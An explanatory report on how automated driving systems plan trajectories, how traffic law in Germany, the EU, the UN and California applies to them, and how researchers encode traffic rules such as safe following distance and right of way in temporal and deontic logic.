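# Traffic law in automated driving: encoding the rules, resolving their conflicts and assigning responsibility

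## How an automated vehicle plans its driving, and what traffic law asks of it

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a journey while nobody on board watches the road. Its automated driving system (ADS), made up of hardware and software, does all the driving under stated conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. The domain might cover certain city districts in fair weather, or motorways below a certain speed. A vehicle with only cruise control and lane keeping is not an automated vehicle, because the person at the wheel still has to supervise them.

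Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, under traffic laws written for human drivers. Making software obey those laws is both an engineering and a legal problem, because someone has to decide what obeying them means when the text is vague and who is responsible when the software fails. Both parts of the problem depend on how an automated driving system (ADS) chooses its next move.

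### From sensors to a trajectory

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) divides an ADS into the usual three stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene, including the vehicle's position and lane, nearby road users and the colour of the traffic light ahead. Prediction estimates where each of those road users will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures, each with a probability. Planning then determines what the vehicle will do.

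The planner in the ADS chooses where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds. It often has two layers: a behaviour planner picks a manoeuvre, such as a change to the left lane, and a motion planner works out how to carry it out. EU law makes a similar distinction. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a "tactical function" includes deciding whether to overtake, when to start and at what speed, while an "operational function" makes the tiny steering and braking corrections that hold the vehicle in its lane. Choosing the destination is neither kind of function, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the main EU text on approving driverless vehicles, excludes trip scheduling and waypoints from the driving task.

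The motion planner produces a trajectory, a planned path stored as a list of points, each with a time, two coordinates, a heading and a speed. The times can determine whether a trajectory is lawful, because two trajectories can follow the same path while one crosses the stop line when the light is yellow and the other crosses it half a second after the light has turned red.

The planner typically computes a new trajectory about ten times a second, so the vehicle drives only the first part of each one before the next replaces it. Ten times a second has been the default rate in Apollo, the open-source driving software published by the Chinese company Baidu. By default, Apollo's trajectories cover the next eight seconds. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a vehicle moves about 1.4 metres between one plan and the next, while each plan covers about 110 metres of road.

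A planned trajectory that would break a rule six seconds from now is not yet a violation, because some fifty or sixty later plans can still correct it. Some rules also depend on past events, which a list of future points does not include. At an American four-way stop, for example, the vehicle that arrived first goes first. To follow such rules, the ADS has to keep a record of past events and check it together with the plan.

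Some developers combine the stages. The British company Wayve, for example, trains a single neural network to go from sensor data to driving, which leaves no obvious place for an engineer to insert a traffic rule. But such a system still has to output a trajectory or something close to it, and other software can check that output.

### Where the rules enter the software

An automated vehicle gets many of the traffic rules it follows from its map. Driverless taxi fleets commonly rely on a detailed map, prepared in advance, that records lane boundaries, stop lines, speed limits, the turns each lane allows and the traffic light that governs it. Somebody has therefore interpreted the law for each street before the vehicle sets off, and that interpretation can become outdated. If a city lowers a speed limit, the map is wrong until the operator updates it.

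The sensors must detect what the map cannot store, such as the current colour of a traffic light, a temporary sign or the flashing lamps of a school bus. A perception error is therefore also a legal error. Manas and colleagues give the example of adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly alters an image so that a neural network mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A planner that relies on this result can follow every rule it has been given and still drive past the stop sign without stopping.

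Traffic law also shapes prediction, though less visibly. An ADS on a priority road normally assumes that a driver waiting in a side street will give way, because the law requires it and most drivers comply. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, describe prediction models that include traffic rules for this reason. A planner that relied completely on this assumption would be driving lawfully, but it would eventually hit someone who failed to give way.

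Finally, traffic rules can constrain the planner's own choice of manoeuvre and trajectory. A rule can remove a manoeuvre from the options. In one design that Manas and colleagues discuss, a no-passing zone disables the lane change for overtaking. A rule can also limit the trajectory, as a speed limit does. Whether such a limit should be absolute or only make a trajectory less attractive is a planner design question, and it also depends on what the law permits when two rules conflict.

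### Where the rules come from, and four kinds of rule

The rules shown on the map and the signs come from several layers of law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires its parties to keep their national rules of the road in line with it in substance. Most European states are parties, but the United States is not. A companion treaty of the same year standardises signs and signals. Domestic law sets the detailed rules. Germany has a single set of federal road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*. In the United States, each state has its own vehicle code, and cities add ordinances on matters such as parking and local turn bans.

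Mehdipour and colleagues observe that traffic rules appear, in ordinary language, in both legislation and driving manuals, and that they vary between countries and within them. Manuals can be awkward sources. In Britain's *Highway Code*, "must" sentences restate legal duties and "should" sentences give advice, but a court may take a failure to follow the advice into account. An engineer who encodes only the "must" sentences therefore leaves out advice that can count against the vehicle if it isn't followed.

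Courts settle what the words mean in particular cases, and in some areas most of the usable content comes from their decisions. In work reviewed by Mehdipour and colleagues, one group formalised the rules for German motorways using the national regulations, the Vienna Convention and court decisions. Signs and road markings are also law, but they apply only to particular places. Under the German regulations a sign overrides the general rule, so priority at a junction can change overnight when the road authority puts up a different sign.

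For software, where a rule comes from matters less than its shape, and most rules have one of four.

Numerical limits are the easiest rules to check. German law caps speed in built-up areas at 50 km/h unless a sign sets a different limit, and the planner can compare that number with the speed at every point of the trajectory. Determining which limit applies is harder, because it depends on whether the vehicle has passed the yellow sign that marks the edge of a town.

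Right-of-way rules determine which road user must yield to another. At a German junction with no priority signs or traffic lights, the driver coming from the right goes first. To apply this rule, an ADS must establish that there is no such sign, identify which vehicle is coming from the right, and estimate whether going now would obstruct that vehicle. The last step is a prediction, so the ADS can misjudge its legal duty even if it has the rule right.

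Some duties of care pose a different difficulty because they are what lawyers call open-textured, meaning they have no fixed measure. California's basic speed law, for example, forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road. The drafters left such terms open deliberately, since no legislature could list the right speed for every combination of conditions. But software needs a measure, so someone at the manufacturer has to choose a number or a function, and a court that later looks at the same scene may choose differently.

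Permissions and exceptions change what the other rules require. In California, a driver facing a red light may turn right after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it. An ADS that never enters on red will obey the law but hold up the vehicles behind it in the turning lane. If it is given the permission without the conditions, it will break the law. The turning driver must also yield to pedestrians in the crosswalk and to any vehicle near enough to be an "immediate hazard", so the exception includes a right-of-way rule that itself depends on an open-textured term.

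Real provisions are often nested like this, which adds to the work of encoding them. Manas and colleagues call encoding an entire traffic code arduous and note that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorway driving or simple intersections. A driverless taxi in a city centre needs more than such a subset.

### A code written for a person

The Vienna Convention defines a driver as a person who drives a vehicle or guides cattle or pack animals along a road, which excludes computers. California's vehicle code also defines a driver as a person. For many rules this is a small drafting matter, because "driver" is merely a label for whatever controls the vehicle. A speed limit, for example, makes just as much sense for software. Other rules depend much more on the driver being human.

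Some traffic rules assume that the driver has a body and a mind. The Convention requires a driver to be in a fit physical and mental condition to drive, and it is hard to say what would meet that requirement for a computer. Other rules assume that someone is in the vehicle. After a collision, the law commonly expects the driver to stop, give a name and address, and help the injured, but an empty taxi can only stop. Each legal system has to expressly assign such duties to a company or to staff who monitor the vehicle remotely.

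Courts also base the standard of care on what a careful person would have noticed and done. An automated vehicle's lidar measures distances in the dark that no person could judge by eye, but the vehicle may be unable to interpret a roadside builder's gesture that anyone would understand. It isn't clear that the same standard suits both human drivers and automated vehicles.

Tolerance of minor violations is perhaps the deepest source of trouble. Human drivers edge over a line to get round a delivery van, and police officers mostly let them, with no need for a written exception. An ADS will do the same only if its developers have allowed for it, by explicit instruction or by training on human driving, and either way the company has made a policy of breaking the rule. Mehdipour and colleagues count informal rules and cultural expectations of reasonable driving among the "rules of the road",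 and they found no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such rules.

Enforcement has the same gap, since a traffic ticket must name a recipient. In *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*, DeGeurin (2026) reported in September that police and states were still working out how to punish the companies.

Legislators have mostly kept the traffic code written for humans and looked for a way to apply it to the ADS, rather than writing a separate code for machines. California's statute on autonomous vehicles, for instance, defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who causes the technology to engage. China took a more direct approach in a September 2025 presentation to the UN's working party on automated vehicles, proposing to apply the same traffic rules to an ADS as to human drivers, according to a summary on the regulation-tracking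 site GlobalAutoRegs.

### The provisions that require compliance

The Vienna Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under Article 34bis, in force since July 2022, a vehicle meets that requirement while it uses an ADS that complies with the domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles, and the domestic legislation on operation. This applies only within the state whose rules the system satisfies. The article contains no traffic rule of its own, but removes an obstacle to automated driving and leaves its regulation to national law.

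Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, permits driverless vehicles only if their equipment can comply with the traffic rules for drivers without human help. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is less strict. Under that Act, a vehicle travels "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This definition allows for the fact that no available system avoids every infraction, and it leaves regulators to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

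EU law works through type-approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the ADS to "comply with traffic rules of the country of operation". The ADS must therefore follow the whole traffic code of whichever member state the vehicle drives in, and a manufacturer that wants to operate across the Union must satisfy twenty-seven codes. The annex does not clarify the vague rules in those codes. It requires the ADS to respect numerical speed limits but also to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users, which is not a numerical standard. Member states also keep the power to regulate how such vehicles circulate.

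The regulation covers passenger or goods vehicles within a predefined area, vehicles on fixed routes between two points, and automated valet parking. Until 2026 the EU allowed such vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a type in a year. The European Commission's amendment of March 2026 prepared the way for valet parking in unlimited numbers and set a few tests for it under the heading of compliance with traffic rules. In one, the vehicle must give way to another car as it leaves its parking space. Valet parking is limited to 30 km/h, so these are probably the least demanding conditions in which compliance will be tested.

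In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets international vehicle standards, approved two instruments with nearly the same technical content. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One, a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it and lets them recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States and China belong. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the global technical regulation as a non-binding template.

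The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the draft, provisionally number 185, counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months. It would take effect on the date of adoption, so not before the end of January 2027. The global technical regulation has already been registered. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that twelve parties, including the EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted on 24 June to add it to the UN's registry, with three abstentions. Registration alone does not put it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, explains that each party is expected to start its own process for adopting the text into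 national law, and may later report that it could not do so. Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for ADS was in force in the United States as of May 2026.

The drafts described by Inside Global Tech require an ADS to comply with traffic laws and to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft of the global technical regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Japan's representative told the World Forum in March that the two texts rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A manufacturer therefore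 has to argue for itself that the vehicle obeys traffic law, and an authority has to judge that argument. A guidance document that should help both was still under revision at the working party's September session.

California regulates automated vehicles through permits. The deployment rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in 2018 required a manufacturer to certify that its ADS was designed to respond to the road in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local regulations, except where safety required otherwise. The DMV overhauled its rules in April 2026. A manufacturer must now test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000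 for heavy ones, and the manufacturer must also prepare a safety case. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its vehicles commits a moving violation, and the DMV can restrict where, when and how fast a fleet drives. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways on the ground that its vehicles posed an "imminent hazard".

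Most of these provisions bind the manufacturer before the vehicle enters traffic, and none of them explains how to show that software obeys a text written for people. The first step is to turn legal sentences into formulas that a machine can check, which engineers have begun to do with language models. Engineers then have to build the formulas into the planner. When the vehicle cannot obey two rules at once, one has to know what the law permits and then rank the rules so that the planner can choose. Police officers, closed lanes and emergency scenes override the ordinary rules and need separate treatment. The remaining tasks are to test whether the vehicle complies and to settle who is responsible when it does not.

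## Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Software can check a trajectory only against conditions that are true or false at each moment, so someone has to rewrite each sentence of the traffic code as a formula, including its vague terms.

*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, published in 2020 by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, sets out a four-step procedure that others have since built on. First, the engineer collects every legal source that bears on the rule. Second, the engineer rewrites the rule in precise ordinary language. Third, the engineer defines predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a traffic scene that software can evaluate, such as "the other vehicle is in the same lane". Finally, the engineer joins the predicates into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold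 always, eventually or until something else happens.

### From legal text to a precise sentence

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations generally requires a driver to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Article 13(5) of the Vienna Convention contains a similar duty. Neither text gives a distance to compare with a measured gap. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff call the convention's rule descriptive: it states only the required result, that no collision follows when the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

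For the first step, Maierhofer and colleagues consulted the legislation, court decisions, a standard legal commentary and lawyers. The second step often splits one provision into several rules. Section 4(1) covers both following distance and sharp braking by the driver in front, so it became two rules with separate conditions. The rewritten sentence on following distance requires the automated vehicle to stay far enough behind every vehicle ahead in its lane to rule out a collision, even if they stop suddenly. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the automated vehicle has a fixed time to restore it. A lawyer who can't read formal logic can check a sentence like this much more easily than the formula.

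In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) split each legal rule into a premise (when the rule applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do). They then search the traffic code for exceptions and add each one to the premise in negated form. They found six exceptions to the German ban on overtaking on the right, spread over two sections of the code and covering dense traffic, slow queues, built-up areas and three types of lane. The exception for built-up areas does not apply on motorways, so the premise must include "not in a built-up area, or on a motorway" in brackets. Without the brackets, the formula would forbid passing on the right even in motorway traffic jams, where the law allows it.

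Writing a traffic rule in logic is often easier than defining its terms. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues distinguish codification, which puts the rule into logical form, from concretisation, which settles what its terms mean in metres and seconds. An engineer can codify "always keep a safe distance" in one line, but a machine cannot check the rule until "safe distance" is defined.

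### Always, eventually and until

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if … then".

| In words | Symbol | True when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G or □ | the statement holds at every moment from now on | the speed stays below the limit |
| Eventually | F or ◇ | the statement holds at some moment from now on | the vehicle leaves the junction |
| Until | U | the first statement holds until the second becomes true, which it must | the vehicle slows until a pedestrian has crossed |

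Mehdipour and colleagues give an example that combines two of them:

G (pedestrian_on_road → (slow_down U pedestrian_on_sidewalk))

In words, the rule is that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the vehicle slows down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. The arrow means "if … then", and logicians count such a statement as true whenever the "if" part is false, so a vehicle that never meets a pedestrian complies with the rule. This inflates compliance statistics, as the recorded traffic data will show.

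The simplest version, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes only the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators, so F[0, 5 s] stop means that the vehicle stops within five seconds. MTL operators can also refer to the past, so O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds". Many traffic rules need such durations, which is why Maierhofer and colleagues chose MTL.

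Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured quantities such as speed and distance. It checks whether a trajectory satisfies a rule and also computes a number called robustness, which measures how far the trajectory is from breaking the rule or, if negative, how badly it breaks it. For a speed limit, the robustness at one moment is the limit minus the speed. "Always" takes the lowest value along the trajectory and "eventually" the highest. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. Suppose the limit is 13.9 m/s and the vehicle drives at 13.2, 13.6 and then 14.1 m/s. The robustness values at those moments are 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2 m/s, so the robustness of "always below the limit" is −0.2 m/s.

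Mehdipour and colleagues found STL to be the preferred logic for rules of the road in the work they reviewed, partly because robustness is a number that a planner can try to increase. But robustness depends only on the worst moment, so speeding by 0.2 m/s for an instant scores the same as doing so for a minute. It is also measured in metres for a distance rule and in metres per second for a speed rule, so an engineer who combines the two must first decide how many metres count as much as one metre per second.

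### The safe following distance, worked through

The predicate "keeps a safe distance" requires a formula for the smallest safe gap. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. The follower also travels for a reaction time t at its original speed before it starts to brake. The leader's braking distance works in the follower's favour, because the leader keeps moving forward while it brakes. The gap d must therefore exceed the follower's reaction distance plus the difference between the two braking distances:

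d = v_f · t + v_f² / (2b_f) − v_l² / (2b_l)

Here f stands for the follower and l for the leader. Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the leader at 25 m/s, with a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s² for both, the values that Rizaldi and colleagues use in a numerical example. The reaction distance is 30 m. The follower then needs 56.3 m to stop and the leader 39.1 m, so the gap must be about 47 m. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet or the vehicle heavy, its braking distance grows to 75 m and the required gap to about 66 m.

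Both results come from the same legal sentence. At a measured gap of 50 m, the robustness is about +3 m with the first set of numbers and about −16 m with the second. Whether the vehicle complies with the law therefore depends on a braking rate that no statute specifies.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses a more cautious version of the same calculation. It assumes that the follower may accelerate throughout its reaction time and then brake only at a guaranteed minimum rate, while the leader brakes as hard as it can. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) explains that an RSS rule pairs a condition, such as this distance, with a proper response that the vehicle must carry out when the condition is about to fail. This makes it possible to prove that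 no collision occurs if every road user, including pedestrians, complies. Engineers designed RSS as a safety model and did not base it on any country's traffic law, so keeping the RSS distance does not in itself show compliance with section 4(1).

The table compares the required gap under different assumptions, always with the follower at 30 m/s and the leader at 25 m/s.

| Assumption | Required gap |
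|---|---|
| Reaction 0.3 s, follower brakes at 10 m/s², leader at 10.5 m/s² (values of Maierhofer and colleagues) | 24 m |
| Reaction 1 s, both brake at 8 m/s² | 47 m |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading in km/h, taken as metres | 54 m |
| Reaction 1 s, follower brakes at 6 m/s², leader at 8 m/s² | 66 m |
| RSS: as in the row above, but the follower first accelerates at 2 m/s² for 1 s | 77 m |
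| Reaction 1 s, follower brakes at 8 m/s², leader stops dead | 86 m |

Maierhofer and colleagues used their values to evaluate recorded traffic, and a manufacturer would have to choose its own. But their values show how far an encoding can differ from legal practice. With both vehicles at 108 km/h, the formula gives a safe gap of only 11 m. The German rule of thumb, known as the half-speedometer rule, gives 54 m, and above 80 km/h the German penalty schedule imposes fines once the gap falls below half of that, here 27 m. A vehicle could therefore satisfy the formula and its operator could still be fined. The survey by Manas and colleagues reports that this encoding incorporated the half-speedometer rule, but the published formula contains only the braking calculation.

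The exception for cutting in completes the rule. Slightly simplified, the formula reads:

G (same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] cut_in_begins → keeps_safe_distance)

The automated vehicle must always keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in the same lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in during the last three seconds. Without this exception, any vehicle that squeezed in ahead would put the automated vehicle in breach. The compound predicate "cut in" requires the other vehicle to occupy more than one lane, overlap the automated vehicle's lane and point towards it. The three seconds run from the start of the manoeuvre, so they expire before a four-second lane change is complete. Maierhofer and colleagues list this period among their user-defined parameters and cite no legal source for it. They did, however, fit it to the neighbouring ban on needless sharp braking. That ban does not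 apply while the gap is too small, so the vehicle may brake hard to restore a safe distance.

### What right of way needs

The software needs two speeds, a gap and a few constants for a following distance, but a model of the whole junction for right of way. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) encodes five German rules: stopping at a stop sign, waiting at a traffic light, priority to the right, priority by signs, and turning left across oncoming traffic.

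Priority to the right is one short sentence in the German regulations. In the formula, the rule applies when the automated vehicle's approach lies to the left of the other vehicle's, no working traffic light controls the intersection, the two have equal priority and their paths cross. The automated vehicle must then either stay out of the intersection or avoid endangering the other vehicle. The formula uses eight predicates, which cover the position of the two approaches, the traffic light, equal priority, three possible turning directions, presence in the intersection, and endangerment.

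Some of these take a good deal of work to evaluate. To decide on equal priority, the software consults a table of sixteen German signs, which assigns each one a value from 0 to 5 for turning left, going straight and turning right. A stop sign counts as 1, a give-way sign as 2, no sign as 3, and a priority road as 4 or 5 depending on the direction. Supplementary plates change these values when they show that the priority road bends, so the table also specifies which sign to read first when several are on one pole. This requires a map that labels each piece of lane as entering the junction, crossing it or leaving it, and that links each sign to its lane.

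The encoding also breaks down "endanger". The German text forbids the driver who must wait from endangering or substantially obstructing the other. The encoding defines a conflict area where the two vehicles' paths cross. The automated vehicle must not be in that area if the other will enter within one second, and must not be within half a second of entering it while the other is there. It also must not cause the other to brake, which is defined as the other being at most 15 m behind it and slowing by at least 1 m/s². By this definition, a driver who lifts off the accelerator at 14 m counts as obstructed, but one who brakes hard at 16 m does not. The reason for braking doesn't matter, so a driver who slows down to look for a house number can cause the automated vehicle to violate the rule.

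Even so, Maierhofer and colleagues leave police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and trams out of their junction encoding, and they assume an unobstructed view.

### What the projects cover, and how often people comply

| Project | Rules in the paper | Lawyers' part | Data and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rizaldi and colleagues, overtaking | 3 formulas from one subsection | two co-authors from a robot-law research centre in Würzburg | one computed trajectory; it satisfied 2 of 3 formulas |
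| Esterle and colleagues, dual carriageways | 6 | none yet; left to future work | unsafe gap 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, motorways | 9 | advice during the encoding | 63% of vehicles kept a safe distance; 37% kept all the rules checked |
| Maierhofer and colleagues, intersections | 5 | support from the Würzburg centre | about 90% kept the stop-sign rule |

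The German regulations have more than fifty sections, so these selections are small, and three of the four include safe distance. The Munich group has put more encoded rules online. Encoding each rule requires someone who understands both the law and the logic, which is why engineers have begun using language models to draft the formulas.

The figures on human drivers are not directly comparable. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from recordings of German motorways that each lasted several seconds, and counted a vehicle as non-compliant if it broke a rule at any point. Esterle and colleagues measured the share of time during which drivers followed too closely. A driver who is too close for one second in ten would count as non-compliant in the first study and as too close 10% of the time in the second. Maierhofer and colleagues also assumed a reaction time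 of 0.3 seconds on the motorways, which is very generous to human drivers, while Esterle and colleagues assumed one second. With a longer reaction time, the 63% would be lower.

High scores should be read as cautiously as low ones. No vehicle in the motorway data broke the rule on forming an emergency lane in a traffic jam, but no such jam occurred in the recordings. The evaluation also left out the rule on vehicles joining from a ramp, because the recorded stretches had no ramps. The 90% for stop signs includes many vehicles that never passed one, so compliance among those that did was lower. Some offenders rolled through slowly, which is plainly unlawful, while others stopped on the line or just past it. In another test, about 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but these were randomly behaving vehicles in a simulator, so the figure doesn't measure how people drive.

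Drivers often break some traffic rules. About 22% of motorway vehicles violated the speed rule, which requires a vehicle to stay within the posted limit and drive slowly enough to stop within its field of view. Esterle and colleagues found that roughly one lane change in four left too small a gap to the vehicle behind, in both the German and the Chinese recordings. Where two lanes merged, about 1% of drivers in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese ones failed to take turns.

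A high violation rate can mean that people ignore the law or that the formula is stricter than the law. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a rate close to 100% probably points to an error in the formula, and they used the recordings to find and correct faulty predicates. For less extreme rates, a lawyer has to look at individual cases to tell which explanation applies.

Later work has reused these encodings more than it has completed them. *SanDRA* (2025), which combines a language model with a check of which positions the vehicle can safely reach, reuses the German safe-distance rule. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) and *MakSafe* (2026) use formal languages that cover space as well as time, which suits rules about lanes and junctions. In *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial on the whole process, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues complain that developers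 typically scatter traffic rules implicitly across the vehicle's software, and argue for keeping them explicit and in one place. This would also let a lawyer or regulator find the rules and the numbers in them.

### Where encodings go wrong

An exception is easy to miss because it may appear many sections away from the rule. Manas and Paschke use a red light as an example in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*. Their first formula requires a vehicle at a red light to stand before the stop line. But a driver may have to cross that line to let an ambulance through, and a monitor using this formula would report a violation. They therefore extended the formula's conclusion so that the vehicle either stands before the line or crosses it with a priority vehicle behind.

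The repaired formula still has gaps. It is also true of a vehicle that stays put and blocks the ambulance, although Manas and Paschke count that as a violation in their tests. It does not check whether the siren or blue light is on, which they acknowledge may need another predicate. They define "in front" as at most one metre away in the same lane, and "behind" similarly. If the same limit applies, the exception starts only when the ambulance is within a metre of the vehicle. Evaluation is also slow, at about 2.7 seconds per rule on average. A planner running ten times a second produces 27 trajectories in that time, so they suggest checking exceptions only when something like a priority vehicle appears.

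Another common error is to use a predicate that the vehicle cannot evaluate from its sensor data. The safe-distance formula requires the leader's maximum braking rate, which depends on tyres, brakes and load that no camera can measure. The intersection rules depend on whether the other vehicle will turn. Software analysing a recording can check where that vehicle went, as Maierhofer and colleagues do to identify oncoming traffic. On the road, an automated vehicle has only a prediction and the other vehicle's turn signal, if the driver uses it. A formula that works well on recorded data may therefore be impossible to evaluate while the vehicle is driving.

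Engineers also have to supply thresholds that the law does not contain. German law sets no duration for the stop at a stop sign, but the encoding requires three seconds, within a metre of the line. Esterle and colleagues found no legal figure for "dense traffic" and settled on eight or more vehicles within 20 m. For the "substantially higher" speed that overtaking requires, they found a court ruling that set a minimum difference of 10 km/h for trucks, and applied it to cars for lack of a better figure. Some thresholds are better supported. Maierhofer and colleagues allow passing on the right at up to 20 km/h more than a queue moving at no more than 60 km/h, and German courts commonly use both figures.

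One remedy is to take the threshold from ordinary driving. Manas and colleagues describe a project that analysed hundreds of lane changes to determine how far a vehicle must drift sideways before it interferes with a neighbouring vehicle, and another that allows 5% above the speed limit to match enforcement. But the legal standard is a careful driver, and not all recorded drivers are careful. In the motorway data, more than a third of vehicles followed too closely even by a lenient standard, and much of that driving would count as lawful under a threshold fitted to it.

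### Proving the checker correct

Some errors lie in the mathematics, and tests may miss them. The safe-distance formula above compares the points where the two vehicles stop, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still moving. Suppose a car at 30 m/s is 10 m behind a lorry at 20 m/s, and both brake at the same instant, the car at 8 m/s² and the lorry at 4 m/s². The car needs 56 m to stop. The lorry needs 50 m and has a 10 m start, so the formula predicts that the car will stop nearly 4 m behind it. In fact, the car hits the lorry after about 1.4 seconds. The necessary gap is 12.5 m, not the 6.25 m that a comparison of stopping points gives.

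Rizaldi and colleagues found the exact conditions for this case using Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The case arises when the leader is slower, brakes less hard and takes longer to stop than the follower. The safe gap is then the square of the speed difference, divided by twice the difference in braking rates. Maierhofer and colleagues avoid this case by assuming the leader can always brake harder than the follower, but that can be false when the leader is a loaded lorry.

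The proof shows that, for every possible combination of speeds, braking rates and starting gap, the checker accepts the gap if and only if no collision follows under the stated model. Testing would cover only the combinations tried. The first version assumed no reaction time. Later work by Rizaldi and colleagues added one, which raised the number of cases from three to five. Isabelle can also generate program code from the proved definitions, which removes most of the risk of a programmer making a mistake when implementing them. A version of the proof dated February 2026, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026), is still available for others to build on.

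A proof does not show that the definitions match the law. German law requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". The overtaking study first formalized this as a requirement to merge back when, and only when, the gap to the overtaken vehicle is safe. A trajectory from an existing planner failed because it did not merge at the first safe moment. The same trajectory passed under a weaker rule, "merge only if the gap is safe". This weaker version, which Esterle and colleagues also adopted in substance, would let a vehicle stay in the left lane for the rest of its journey. A time limit on the return would be a sensible compromise, but someone would have to choose the number of seconds.

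### Duties, permissions and exceptions

Temporal logic sorts trajectories into those that satisfy a formula and those that do not. It has no separate way to express that a driver may, must or must not do something, and this caused the problem with the ambulance. Manas and Paschke turned a duty to make way into an option by adding "or the vehicle crosses the line". To capture the duty, they would need a second formula that requires the vehicle to move, and a way to establish that it takes priority over the first.

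Deontic logic makes these distinctions directly, with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. Defeasible logic adds rules that hold unless a stronger rule defeats them, and an explicit statement of which rule is stronger. Researchers combined the two to encode the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). Traffic there keeps to the left, so the basic rule prohibits overtaking on the left. An exception, for instance for a vehicle that is waiting to turn right, is a separate, stronger rule. When the legislature adds an exception, the engineer adds a rule and leaves the original unchanged, whereas in the temporal-logic encodings the engineer has to edit the premise and get the brackets right again.

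This kind of logic can also expose a badly drafted duty. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applies it to the RSS rule against hitting anyone from behind. If a collision becomes unavoidable through no fault of the vehicle, the duty remains in force even though no controller can satisfy it. The paper's revised rule forbids the vehicle from deliberately causing a rear-end collision, so the duty no longer applies once the vehicle cannot affect the outcome. The paper also finds a gap in the RSS principle that right of way is given, not taken. Every driver can comply by waiting forever unless the rule adds that some vehicle must be given right of way.

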